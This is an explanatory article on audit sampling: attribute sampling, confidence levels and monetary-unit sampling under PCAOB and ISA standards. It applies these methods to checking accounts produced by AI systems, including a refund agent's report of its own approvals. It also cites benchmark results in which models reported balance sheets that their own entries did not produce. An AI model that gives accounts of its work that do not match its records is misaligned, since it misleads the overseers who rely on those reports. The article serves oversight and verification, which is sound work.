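# Audit sampling as a check on records and accounts produced by AI systems

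## Accounts, records and the evidence behind them

Audit sampling means judging a large set of records by examining some of them. An independent auditor has to decide whether a firm's financial statements are fair. A large company may book hundreds of thousands of sales in a year. The auditor picks perhaps a hundred, checks for evidence that each took place as recorded, and draws a conclusion about all the year's sales.

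The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its rule on sampling, *AS 2315*, covers any procedure that an auditor applies to less than 100 percent of the items in a balance or class of transactions in order to evaluate the whole. The PCAOB lets auditors weigh the time and money needed to examine every item against the harm that a wrong conclusion from a sample might do.

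Accountants developed audit sampling to check books that people kept. AI systems now keep some books and also write reports of their own work, and someone has to check those reports.

### One sale, from delivery to published total

Suppose a wholesaler delivers twelve pumps to a builder on 14 March, at €400 each. The warehouse prints a delivery note and the builder's foreman signs it. The office sends an invoice for €4,800. A bookkeeper then makes an entry in the ledger, the firm's running list of transactions, adding €4,800 to both the year's sales and what the builder owes. In April the builder pays, and a line for €4,800 appears on the wholesaler's bank statement. At the end of the year the accounting system adds up 40,000 sales entries and the wholesaler publishes the total, €61 million, in its annual report.

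The delivery is the event. The delivery note, the invoice, the ledger entry and the line on the bank statement are records, meaning entries or source documents about one event. The €61 million is an account, meaning a summary of many events. (Bookkeepers also call a single customer's page an account, but here the word always means the summary.) The record-keeper is the person, firm or AI system that makes or holds the records under audit, in this example the wholesaler. The bank produced its statement, but the auditor may well see it only as a file from the wholesaler.

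An auditor follows this chain backwards, first checking that the ledger entries add up to €61 million. PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the audit file to demonstrate that the accounting records agree or reconcile with the financial statements. The auditor then takes a sample of sales entries and, for each one, looks for the invoice, the signed delivery note that supports it, and the payment. If the invoice bills twelve pumps and the foreman signed for ten, the entry is €800 too high.

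PCAOB's *AS 1105* lists the procedures available for this work. The auditor can inspect a document, recalculate a sum, or write to the builder and ask what it owed on 31 March. A reply that the outside party sends directly to the auditor is an external confirmation. The standard treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. It does not require auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, so forged documents could go undetected.

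Walking backwards from the ledger cannot find sales that were never recorded. If the wholesaler shipped pumps and never booked the sale, the ledger has no entry for the auditor to pick. To find omissions, as the PCAOB points out, the auditor must draw the sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For unbooked sales, that means starting from the shipping documents and walking forwards to the ledger. Auditors call the claim that recorded sales happened "occurrence" and the claim that all sales are in the ledger "completeness". A sample that supports one claim may provide no evidence for the other.

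This is why auditors are careful about the word "population". IAASA's *ISA 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's text of the international standard on sampling, defines it as the entire set of data from which the auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions. In practice, the data sampled can differ from the data the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. If an auditor wants to draw a conclusion about all the wholesaler's sales but takes the sample from the ledger, the sample covers only the sales recorded there.

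### Whether a rule was kept and whether an amount is right

One of the two questions an auditor can ask about a sampled record is whether it followed procedure. Suppose the wholesaler requires a manager to approve every payment to a supplier. Auditors call such a rule a control, and a record that breaks it a deviation. Each payment either breaks the rule or doesn't, so the test produces a rate, such as two deviations in a sample of 80. Before drawing the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the largest share of deviations that would still allow reliance on the control. The PCAOB mentions 5 percent or less where the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control, and 10 percent or more where other tests will provide some of the evidence. If the paperwork for a selected payment is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts the payment as a deviation.

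The other question is how much money an account is misstated by. A misstatement here is the recorded amount minus the correct amount. If record *i* shows *Y<sub>i</sub>* and the correct amount is *X<sub>i</sub>*, its misstatement is *D<sub>i</sub>* = *Y<sub>i</sub>* − *X<sub>i</sub>*, and the misstatement of the whole account is the sum of the *D<sub>i</sub>*. (The definition in PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 14* is wider and includes wrong classification and disclosure, whether from honest error or fraud.) *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field from National Academies Press, gives an example with five records of $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100. They are overstated by $30, $40, $60, $50 and $100, so the $2,000 account is $280 too high.

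An auditor who tests only a sample must project the errors found in it onto all the items. In a PCAOB example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The true figure may be higher than this best estimate, so the auditor also needs some margin between the estimate and the largest acceptable misstatement.

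A payment can pass one of these tests and fail the other. One without a manager's signature may still have gone to the right supplier for the right sum, so the PCAOB expects a given rate of deviations to produce a lower rate of misstatements. A manager may also sign for a payment that is too large. An auditor may use a single sample for both tests but must evaluate the deviations and the misstatements separately.

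PCAOB's *AS 2105* adopts the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. An auditor cannot compute a sample size from this test, so the standard requires the auditor to turn it into a specified amount for the financial statements as a whole, and then to set a lower amount, the tolerable misstatement, for each account. The amount for each account must be lower because several misstatements, each too small to matter alone, can add up to a material one.

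Under PCAOB's *AS 2810*, however, an intentional misstatement can be material even when the sum is small, and the auditor may not assume that any error or fraud is an isolated occurrence. An extra €800 on the builder's invoice is tiny compared with €61 million, but if a manager added it deliberately, it bears on every other invoice that manager handled.

### How statistics entered the audit

Auditors were testing samples before they could measure how strong the resulting evidence was. Lewis A. Carman's article *The Efficacy of Tests* appeared in *The American Accountant* in December 1933. According to National Academies Press' *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*, it was the first accounting publication to use a probability model to compute the risk of sampling. The early applications seem to have been limited to tests of procedure, where the answer for each record is yes or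 no and the mathematics is easy.

The next step owes a good deal to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, later Deloitte, Haskins & Sells. In *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling*, Stringer (1972) dated his interest to a journal article by Howard Stettler that he read in January 1954. The profession was moving slowly in the same direction, partly for defensive reasons. Large corporations had already begun to use statistical sampling in their own accounting. In *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, Tucker and Lordi (1997) recount that some accountants also doubted the traditional approach would hold up in court against a statistician. In February 1962 a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants declared statistical sampling permissible but left auditors to judge how precise and reliable a sample had to be. Haskins & Sells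 adopted Stringer's sampling plan the same year, according to Tucker (1994).

Stringer had to solve a problem specific to amounts, which is that most records are right. One study in the National Academies Press survey found a median error rate of 2.4 percent across 55 audits of receivables, the sums that customers owe. At that rate, a sample of 100 records contains about two errors on average. The researchers had picked data sets with many errors, so ordinary books probably have fewer, and samples with no errors are common.

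Textbook methods work badly when a sample contains no errors. If the auditor estimates total error from the errors in the sample, the estimated spread is zero, and the formula implies perfect certainty. If the auditor instead averages the correct amounts in the sample and multiplies by the number of records, different clean samples give different totals, even though the auditor found no errors in any of them. Stringer told the American Statistical Association in 1963 that, from the auditor's point of view, all samples without errors should lead to the same evaluation.

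With Frederick Stephan, a statistician at Princeton, he had devised a plan that met this demand and could set an upper limit on the total error even when the sample contained no errors. It was apparently the first form of what auditors now call monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor samples individual dollars or euros and examines the records that contain them. But the plan assumed that every error was an overstatement no larger than the recorded amount.

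Statistical sampling never became compulsory, and the PCAOB still accepts samples that auditors choose and evaluate by judgement. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the current British standard, a sample counts as statistical only if the auditor selects the items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the result. Only a statistical sample lets the auditor calculate the risk that the items drawn are misleading.

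### Accounts produced by AI systems

An AI-produced account is a statement that sums up many events and takes its figures or wording, wholly or partly, from an AI system. The term covers quite different arrangements, and three cases will help distinguish them.

In the simplest case, suppliers email invoices to a company as PDF files, the company stores them, and a language model reads each one and writes the matching entry in the books. The year's total purchases are then the sum of entries that no person typed. The vendor DualEntry tested general-purpose models on similar work and argued, in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, that a model inside accounting software has to create structured records such as journal entries and bills, which is a different task from writing text.

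The software now does the bookkeeping, but suppliers still write the invoices, so the auditor's position is fairly familiar. The PCAOB staff guidance *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* gives an example with the same arrangement, in which the vendor is the outside source and the PDF, as the company received it, is the original document. The auditor has to consider whether the file was changed after the company received it. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must find out how the company receives and keeps such files, and must test either the files for changes or the controls that guard against them (PCAOB, 2025).

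The second case is an agent that reports its own actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in a series of steps, using other software. Suppose an online shop has an agent handle its refund requests, with the rule that a member of staff must approve any refund over €200. At the end of the month, the agent reports that it settled 9,200 requests and obtained approval wherever the rule required it. This report is an account, even though its most important part describes conduct, not money. The records are the entries that the shop's payment system makes whenever money goes out, which the agent cannot edit. An auditor can sample those entries and check that each refund over €200 has a staff approval. A refund that lacks a required approval is a deviation, like the wholesaler's unsigned payments.

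In the third case, one system writes both the report and the records behind it. A firm gives an AI system a year's documents, and the system makes the ledger entries and then draws up the balance sheet, the statement of what the firm owns and owes on a given day. Researchers already test models on this work. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a benchmark built by the New York team Penrose Labs to measure how well models close the books of a real business. FinBalance gives models source documents from several industries and asks for journal entries and a final balance sheet. Its designers replayed each model's entries to see what balance sheet they produced. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, the tested models often wrote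 plausible-looking entries, but the balance sheets they reported differed significantly from the ones their entries produced.

Replaying the entries takes little effort, so an auditor can check every entry instead of a sample. A mismatch proves that the account does not follow from its own records. A match proves much less, because a system that writes both the records and the account can make them agree whether or not the events took place. The auditor then needs something the system did not write, such as the supplier's copy of an invoice or a reply from the bank. The refund agent would also fall into this third case if the shop let it keep the payment log.

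All three accounts rest on more records than anyone will read, so the obvious proposal is to examine a random sample. Probability theory covers only one step between that sample and a conclusion about the account, the inference from the sampled records to the rest. The PCAOB states that, strictly, the evaluation of a sample concerns only the likelihood that misstatements and deviations are proportionately included in it, not how the auditor treats them. An auditor may draw a false refund entry, examine it, and still accept it as genuine.

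## Why the number of records examined matters more than the number that exist

The online shop's agent reported that it had obtained a staff approval for every refund over €200. Suppose there were 3,000 such refunds that month. An auditor picks 59 of them at random, looks for the approval on each, and finds all 59. The auditor can now put a limit on how many of the other 2,941 lack an approval, even though nobody has read them.

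Attribute sampling sets an upper limit on the rate of a yes-or-no fault, such as a missing approval on a refund. Deriving the limit takes only multiplication if the auditor picks refunds at random and notices every missing approval in the sample.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose one refund in twenty lacks the required approval. A refund picked at random then has a 95 percent chance of being in order. The chance that two picks are both in order is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. For ten picks it is about 60 percent, and for 59 picks it is 4.9 percent. If more than 5 percent of refunds lacked approval, an auditor would be even less likely to find all 59 in order.

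In general, if a share *p* of the records are deviations and the auditor picks *n* of them, the chance that every pick misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants the smallest *n* that brings this chance down to 5 percent or less. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 records. For 1 percent it is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299.

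When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*, which can be worked out without a calculator. That gives 60 records for 5 percent and 300 for 1 percent. An auditor who has examined *n* records and found no deviation can also put the upper limit at about 3/*n*, which for 100 clean records is 3 percent.

Halving the tolerable rate doubles the number of records to examine. Raising confidence takes much less additional work. At a tolerable rate of 5 percent, a clean sample of 45 records gives 90 percent confidence and a clean sample of 90 gives 99 percent, so doubling the sample cuts the risk of missing the problem to a tenth.

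Some firms cap their sample sizes even when the calculation gives a larger number. *FRC's thematic review of audit sampling*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland, reports that the institute regularly finds such caps on its monitoring visits, although large firms generally no longer allow them. A cap of 60 records is enough when the tolerable error rate is 5 percent, but if the auditor can tolerate only 1 percent, a sample of 60 has a 55 percent chance of missing a problem of that size.

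### Why the size of the population drops out

The formula gives a sample size of 59 whether the month has 3,000 refunds or 3 million, because the number of refunds does not appear in it. The chance that a randomly picked refund is a deviation equals the share of refunds that are deviations, which is 5% for both 150 out of 3,000 and 150,000 out of 3 million.

The formula is exact only if the auditor could pick the same record twice. In practice auditors don't, so each clean record they pick leaves the deviations as a slightly larger share of the remaining records, and the next pick is slightly more likely to find one. Allowing for this gives the following sample sizes for a tolerable rate of 1 percent, 95 percent confidence and no deviations found.

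| Records in the population | Deviations at a rate of 1 percent | Records to examine | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

The required sample size levels off as the population grows because removing checked records from the pool only helps when the sample is a large share of the population. With 1,000 records and 10 deviations, an auditor who has drawn 257 clean records has 743 left, including all 10 deviations. The chance that the next pick is a deviation has risen from 1 percent to 1.35 percent. With a million records and the same deviation rate, 298 clean picks raise the chance from 1 percent to only 1.0003 percent. A small population therefore needs a somewhat smaller sample.

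The same pattern appears in *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a test that allows for an occasional deviation, with a tolerable rate of 5 percent, the auditor needs 45 records from a population of 50, 87 from 500, and 93 from either 5,000 or 100,000. The AICPA says it is generally appropriate to treat any population over 5,000 as infinite. The PCAOB likewise says that the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small.

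Testing a fixed percentage of the records is therefore a mistake. A 10 percent rule gives 20 records out of 200, and even if all 20 are clean, the auditor cannot rule out a deviation rate of 13 percent. For a million records, the same rule requires reading 100,000, although 299 clean ones would be enough to support a limit of 1 percent.

### When the sample contains a deviation

If one of the 59 refunds has no approval, the auditor can no longer conclude, at 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 5 percent. An auditor who wants the test to allow for one deviation has to plan a larger sample.

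The calculation now needs the chance of finding no deviation or exactly one, which is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* *p* (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

The factor *n* appears because the single deviation could turn up at any of the *n* picks. At a deviation rate of 5 percent, this sum first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 93. The calculation works the same way when more deviations are allowed. These are the sample sizes at 95 percent confidence for a large population.

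| Tolerable rate | No deviation allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The extra records reduce the risk of a false alarm. If the agent misses 1 percent of its approvals, it is well within a tolerable rate of 5 percent, but a sample of 59 will still contain at least one deviation 45 percent of the time, and the agent will fail a test it should have passed. The chance of such a failure falls to 24 percent with 93 records and one deviation allowed, and to 13 percent with 124 records and two allowed. The required sample grows steeply as the true rate approaches the tolerable one. Where auditors expect a rate of 3 percent and can tolerate 5, the AICPA gives a sample of 361, but adds that it does not mean to suggest that testing on this scale would be worth the cost.

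The auditor can use the sample result to rule out deviation rates above an upper limit, which is the rate at which a result this good would turn up only 5 percent of the time. In the AICPA's tables, the limit for a sample of 60 records is 4.9 percent if the auditor finds no deviations, 7.7 percent for one and 10.2 percent for two. One deviation in 60 is a rate of 1.7 percent, which is the best single estimate for the population, but the sample is too small to exclude a rate more than four times as high.

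The PCAOB's example also uses a sample of 60 records, with a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent. An auditor who finds no deviations can accept the sampling risk, and two or more may make it unacceptable. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but that result would also fail by the AICPA's figures, which put the upper limit on the deviation rate at 7.7 percent.

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts at six of the largest accounting firms. Two said that an auditor who finds one deviation may double the sample and rely on the control if no further deviation appears. This policy raises the risk of accepting a control that fails too often. An auditor who starts with 59 records would accept a control with a 5 percent deviation rate 5.6 percent of the time, against 4.9 percent without the option to extend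 the sample. With 22 records to start and a tolerable rate of 10 percent, the risk rises from 9.8 to 12.2 percent.

Examining more records after a sample fails slightly raises the risk of accepting a deviation rate that is too high, but an auditor can avoid this by planning the extra steps in advance. The AICPA describes a plan with up to four steps for a tolerable rate of 5 percent and 90 percent confidence. The first step takes 50 records, five more than a single-step test that allows no deviations, and in return the auditor has the option to continue. If the true deviation rate is 0.5 percent, the auditor examines 65 records on average, compared with 77 for a single-step test that allows one deviation.

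### What 95 percent confidence means

Confidence is the probability that the sampling procedure would expose a problem of the maximum tolerable size, if one existed and the auditor recognised every false record examined. For example, an auditor who draws 59 records from each of a hundred populations with a deviation rate of exactly 5 percent will find at least one deviation in about 95 of the populations and pass the other five or so.

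The calculation behind a 95 percent confidence level assumes a bad population and gives the chance of drawing a clean sample from it. People often read the figure as a 95 percent chance that the population is fine. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, reviewed the sampling methods of seven large firms in 2023. Its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* says that a test at 95 percent confidence gives the auditor a 95 percent probability that the balance is not materially misstated. To work out that probability from a clean sample, the auditor also needs the probability that the population was bad before anyone looked.

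Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this ingredient matters. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the agent obtains every approval or it misses 5 percent of them. Let π be the auditor's probability, before sampling, that the agent misses 5 percent. A clean sample of 59 has a probability of 0.0485 if it does, and is certain if it doesn't. After a clean sample, the probability that the agent misses 5 percent is

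0.0485π / (0.0485π + 1 − π).

An auditor who began at 50 percent ends at 4.6 percent, close to the figure the FRC's reading would give. One who began at 10 percent, after years of clean tests, ends at 0.5 percent. One who began at 90 percent, with good reason to suspect the agent, ends at 30 percent. All three saw the same 59 approvals, and the sampling procedure had the same 95 percent confidence.

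A Bayesian auditor would normally spread the prior probability over every possible deviation rate. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the result is almost the same as with the ordinary method, and 58 clean records leave a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 5 percent. But that prior is a strange one for an audit, because it treats the control as equally likely to fail on 80 to 90 percent of records as on 0 to 10 percent. An auditor who has last year's results would hardly believe that.

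The PCAOB offers auditors a model that uses something like a prior. The auditor judges how likely a serious misstatement is to arise and slip past the firm's controls, then multiplies that by the chances that the auditor's other tests and the sample will miss it. The product is the chance, as judged beforehand, that the accounts are wrong and the audit passes them. This differs from the chance that accounts which have passed are wrong. For the suspicious auditor above, the product is 0.9 × 0.0485, or 4.4 percent, while the probability after the clean sample is 30 percent. The second figure is larger because it is a share of only the populations that pass, and this auditor expects most populations to be bad and fail the test.

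### The levels that large firms use

Auditing standards don't fix a confidence level. According to *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025), they generally refer only to "low" or "acceptable" risk, and 5 percent is a common rule of thumb. For tests of controls, the PCAOB gives a risk of 5 to 10 percent as an example for auditors who prefer to express risk in numbers.

Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues gave figures for their tests of controls. Four work at 90 percent confidence or at 90 to 95 percent, and the fifth uses anything from 60 to 90. Two use a tolerable rate of 10 percent as standard, and the others use ranges that start at 5 or 6 percent and end at 9.5 or 10. Nearly all plan for no deviations. At 90 percent confidence and above, these choices lead to samples of between 22 and 59 records. A clean sample of 22 allows the auditor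 to say, with 90 percent confidence, that the control fails less than one time in ten, which is a much weaker conclusion than a clean sample of 59 supports.

In its later review of seven firms, the FRC found a similar spread. For a control that operates many times a day, the firms' samples ranged from 10 to 60, with the extremes reserved for special situations. Two firms let auditors plan for one deviation, which raises the sample from 25 to 40. On the AICPA's figures for 90 percent confidence, the upper limit on the deviation rate is 8.8 percent for 25 records with no deviations and 9.4 percent for 40 records with one, so the larger sample allows for a deviation but does not lower the limit.

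Confidence levels vary far more when auditors test amounts. Respondents to Christensen and colleagues gave ranges from as low as 30 percent up to about 95 percent. In the FRC's review, firms typically required 90 to 95 percent for the riskiest balances, 70 percent for medium risk and 33 to 50 percent for low risk. A test with 33 percent confidence misses a problem of the tolerable size two times in three, so it would be pointless as the only evidence.

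The sample usually isn't the auditor's only evidence. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor judges that controls would let half of the serious misstatements through and that other tests would miss 30 percent of those. The sample can then miss 33 percent of the rest and still keep the overall risk at 5 percent, since 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.05. In an attribute test with a 5 percent tolerable rate, that would reduce the sample from 59 records to 22.

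Testing fewer records is justified only if the two judgements behind the smaller sample are sound. FRC inspectors found several audits in which teams picked too few records because they had claimed more evidence from other procedures than they had obtained. Teams rarely wrote down their reasons. A few firms struggled at first to explain how their methods followed from the underlying statistics.

Another mistake is to add together the confidence levels from separate tests. A diagram in the FRC's review could lead readers to do this, because it shows 60 percent from tests of controls and 30 percent from the sample in a row joined by plus signs, which suggests a total of 90 percent. If the first test misses a problem 40 percent of the time, the second misses it 70 percent of the time, and the two are independent, both miss it 28 percent of the time, so the combined confidence is 72 percent.

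Despite this variety, the firms largely agree when they start from the same inputs. The FRC entered a balance of £31.5 million, a largest acceptable misstatement of £1.2 million, a high level of risk and no other evidence into each firm's calculator. The calculators gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 records. The tolerable misstatement is 3.8 percent of the balance (1.2/31.5), for which the shortcut 3/*p* gives 79, although a test of sums also requires the auditor to weight the selection by amount.

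### Rare faults and separate groups

Attribute sampling puts an upper limit on the rate of faults, not the number. For the wholesaler with 40,000 sales entries, 299 clean records support the conclusion that fewer than 1 percent are false, which could still mean almost 400 false sales. For a firm with a million entries, the same 299 clean records could still mean almost 10,000. The sample can stay the same size because the number of faults that could go undetected is allowed to grow with the population.

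If the auditor cares about the number of faults, the sample has to grow in proportion to the population. In the extreme case of a single bad record, an auditor who examines *n* out of *N* records finds it with probability *n*/*N*. To be 95 percent sure of finding one forged invoice among 40,000, the auditor must examine 38,000 of them. A sample of 299 has a 0.7 percent chance of including it.

An auditor can examine a smaller share of the records when more of them are bad, but that share can still be large. If a population contains ten bad records, the auditor has to examine about 26 percent of it, whatever its size, to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one. That is 258 records out of 1,000 and about 259,000 out of a million. With a hundred bad records, the share is about 3 percent.

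Testing a large share of a small population can still miss a failure. For controls that operate once a quarter, the AICPA suggests testing two of the four occasions, and the firms in the FRC's review test between one and three. If the control failed in one quarter, an auditor who tests two at random has a 50 percent chance of picking that quarter. The auditor would have to test all four to have at least 95 percent confidence of finding the failure.

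Random sampling is a poor way to find problems that matter even if they happen only once. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting some sampling risk, including any item that could by itself be misstated by more than the tolerable amount. All six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues require or encourage auditors to individually test items larger than that amount. Selecting items by size would also miss a single forged invoice for an ordinary sum.

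*Making sense of sampling*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, urges firms to ask whether they need a different approach when a population contains many thousands of items and they plan to rely on a test of details alone. One alternative is to have software check every record. If the shop keeps refunds and approvals in two databases, a query can match all 3,000 in seconds, and no sampling risk remains. One firm told the FRC that it expected sampling to become a "last resort" for cases where neither such analysis nor controls would work. A person still has to sample when the check means reading a document or writing to a customer.

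The other hard case is when one sample has to support several conclusions. Suppose the shop sells in twelve countries, with 250 refunds over €200 in each. In eleven of them the agent obtains every approval. In the twelfth, staff are in another time zone and half the refunds go out without approval. That makes 125 deviations in 3,000, or 4.2 percent, within the tolerable rate of 5 percent. A random sample of 59 from the whole month would contain no deviations 8 percent of the time, and the auditor would correctly conclude that the overall rate is below 5 percent. But the sample would be weak evidence about the twelfth country, since it would include only about five records from there, and five clean records put an upper limit of 45 percent on that country's rate.

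An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about each country needs a sample from each. With 250 refunds per country, and after the reduction for a small population, that takes 51 records per country and 612 in all, about ten times the original sample. The sample grows in the same way if the auditor wants a conclusion about each month, product line or version of the agent's software. The increase is easy to overlook because 612 records from one population would support a very tight limit, while 51 from each of twelve support only a loose limit for each.

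With many groups, chance is also more likely to produce a misleading result. If all twelve countries had deviation rates at the tolerable limit, each would have up to a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 46 percent. An agent that misses a harmless 1 percent in every country would produce about six deviations among the 612 records, so if no deviations were allowed, several countries would fail without having a serious problem. The auditor can allow one deviation per country, but would then need a larger sample in all twelve.

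## Monetary-unit sampling: testing sums of money

A limit on the share of false records is a poor guide to how much money is wrong. If a sample of 299 from the wholesaler's 40,000 sales entries contains no false ones, the account could still contain almost 400 at 95 percent confidence. If those are of average size, about €1,500 each, they total about €600,000. But if the largest entry is €100,000, the sample alone shows only that the false entries total less than €40 million, two thirds of the account.

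Monetary-unit sampling, which grew out of Stringer's plan, avoids this problem because a record's chance of selection is proportional to its amount. The auditor then gets a limit expressed in money.

### Why ordinary averages fail

Stringer objected that the textbook methods give the auditor a margin of zero when a sample contains no errors. The methods also have trouble with samples that do contain errors, because the margin depends on how much those errors vary.

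Suppose 1 percent of the records are overstated and the auditor examines 100 records. About 37 percent of such samples contain no errors and give an upper limit of zero. A sample with only one small error gives both a low estimate and a narrow margin, so the limit is too low exactly when the estimate is too low.

Frost and Tamura (1987), whose figures National Academies Press reprints, calculated how often the true misstatement lies above the upper end of a 95 percent interval when all errors are overstatements. This should happen 2.5 percent of the time. With 100 records, it happened 48.5 percent of the time at an error rate of 1 percent and 21.6 percent at an error rate of 4 percent. With 800 records and an error rate of 1 percent, it still happened 14.4 percent of the time.

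Neter and Loebbecke (1975) ran a similar test on populations built from real audit data, drawing 600 samples of 100 records from each. In one population with errors in 0.5 percent of the records, intervals that should have contained the true value 95.4 percent of the time contained it 30.5 percent of the time. An auditor can avoid the zero margin by averaging the correct amounts instead of the errors, but that estimate was typically off by 18 to 36 percent of the total. On a €50 million account, that is €9 million to €18 million, which is far too coarse to detect a misstatement of €1.5 million.

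### Sampling euros instead of records

Monetary-unit sampling treats a €50 million account as 50 million separate euros. If the books show €100,000 for a record that should be €60,000, the method spreads the error evenly, so that each of the 100,000 recorded euros is 40 percent false. Auditors call this fraction, the misstatement divided by the recorded amount, the taint. The total misstatement is the recorded total multiplied by the average taint of a euro. The auditor knows the recorded total, so needs only an upper limit on the average taint to get an upper limit on the total misstatement.

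The tolerable misstatement of €1.5 million is 3 percent of €50 million. If 3 percent of the euros were wholly false, the 3/*p* shortcut for a clean sample would give 100 picks. In money, the calculation is

*n* = recorded total × 3.00 / tolerable misstatement = 50 × 3.00 / 1.5 = 100.

The 3.00 is the reliability factor for 95 percent confidence. *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method* (Lakis and Masiulevičius, 2017) gives 4.61 for 99 percent and 0.7 for 50 percent. The sampling interval, here €500,000, is the recorded total divided by the sample size.

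The auditor now lists the records with a running total and picks a random starting point between 1 and 500,000. If it is 210,000, the auditor examines the record containing the 210,000th euro, then the one containing the 710,000th, and so on in steps of 500,000. The list might begin like this.

| Record | Amount | Running total | Selection points inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €90,000 | €90,000 | none |
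| 2 | €300,000 | €390,000 | 210,000 |
| 3 | €1,200,000 | €1,590,000 | 710,000 and 1,210,000 |
| 4 | €45,000 | €1,635,000 | none |
| 5 | €100,000 | €1,735,000 | 1,710,000 |
| 6 | €0 | €1,735,000 | none |

Record 3 would have been selected from any starting point, because the selection points lie €500,000 apart and every record of €500,000 or more contains at least one. A smaller record's chance of selection is its amount divided by this interval, which is 20 percent for a record of €100,000 and 1 percent for one of €5,000. Record 6 could not be selected.

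The guarantee that large records will be selected depends on the fixed spacing. Some auditors instead draw a new random point within each block of €500,000. A record of €600,000 that straddles two blocks can then be missed, and only records of at least twice the interval are certain to be selected. Fixed spacing can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval, but shuffling the records first prevents this.

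In practice, auditors examine the large records separately. In an AICPA example, a company adds $2 million of buildings and equipment, of which five items make up $1.6 million and 400 make up the rest. The auditor examines the five in full. Although this covers 80 percent of the money, whether to sample the 400 still depends on the risk of a serious misstatement in the remaining $400,000.

Once false records are smaller than the sampling interval, splitting them further hardly changes the chance of catching the false sum. Suppose someone has added €1.5 million of invented sales to the €50 million account. If they are recorded as three sales of €500,000, all three are certain to be selected. If the selections are independent, the sample misses every invented sale 3.5 percent of the time when there are 15 sales of €100,000, and 4.9 percent of the time when there are 300 sales of €5,000. An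 auditor who instead picked 100 records at random from a list of 10,000 would miss all 15 of the €100,000 sales 86 percent of the time.

### From one error to an upper limit

Suppose the auditor examines every record selected from the €50 million account and finds one error. Record 5 shows €100,000 but the correct amount is €60,000, so its taint is 0.4.

To project the error, the auditor multiplies the taint by the interval, 0.4 × €500,000 = €200,000. A record of €100,000 had a one-in-five chance of selection, so it represents five such records, each overstated by €40,000. The auditor examines every record of €500,000 or more, so an error in one of these needs no projection, and the auditor adds the actual error to the total.

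The best estimate of the misstatement is therefore €200,000, well below the tolerable €1.5 million. To find the upper limit, the auditor uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how many false euros a sample will contain when they are rare. If the average number is *λ*, the chance of finding none is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent at *λ* = 3.00. The chance of finding at most one is *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>(1 + *λ*), which falls to 5 percent at about *λ* = 4.75. One wholly false euro in the sample thus raises the factor by 1.75, a second by another 1.55 and a third by another 1.46.

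Stringer's idea was to count a partly false euro as a fraction of an error. He ranked the taints from largest to smallest and multiplied each by the corresponding step. The result is the Stringer bound, the best known and most widely used limit of its kind:

interval × (3.00 + 1.75*t*<sub>1</sub> + 1.55*t*<sub>2</sub> + 1.46*t*<sub>3</sub> + …).

With one taint of 0.4, the bound is

€500,000 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.4) = €1.85 million.

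This is above the tolerable misstatement of €1.5 million, so the auditor can't accept the account on this evidence. The exact binomial calculation, with factors of 2.95 and 1.71, gives €1.82 million and the same decision.

The €1.85 million is made up of the €200,000 projected error, the €1.5 million allowance that would apply even if the sample had no errors, and a further €150,000 allowance because it had one. The best estimate suggests that the account isn't badly wrong, but a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a large error.

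Any error, however small, would have pushed the bound over the limit, because the auditor chose 100 picks so that a clean sample would just reach it. For example, a €100 overstatement on a €10,000 record has a taint of 0.01 and moves the bound to about €1,509,000. Correcting record 5 doesn't help much, since it removes only €40,000 and leaves a bound of €1.81 million.

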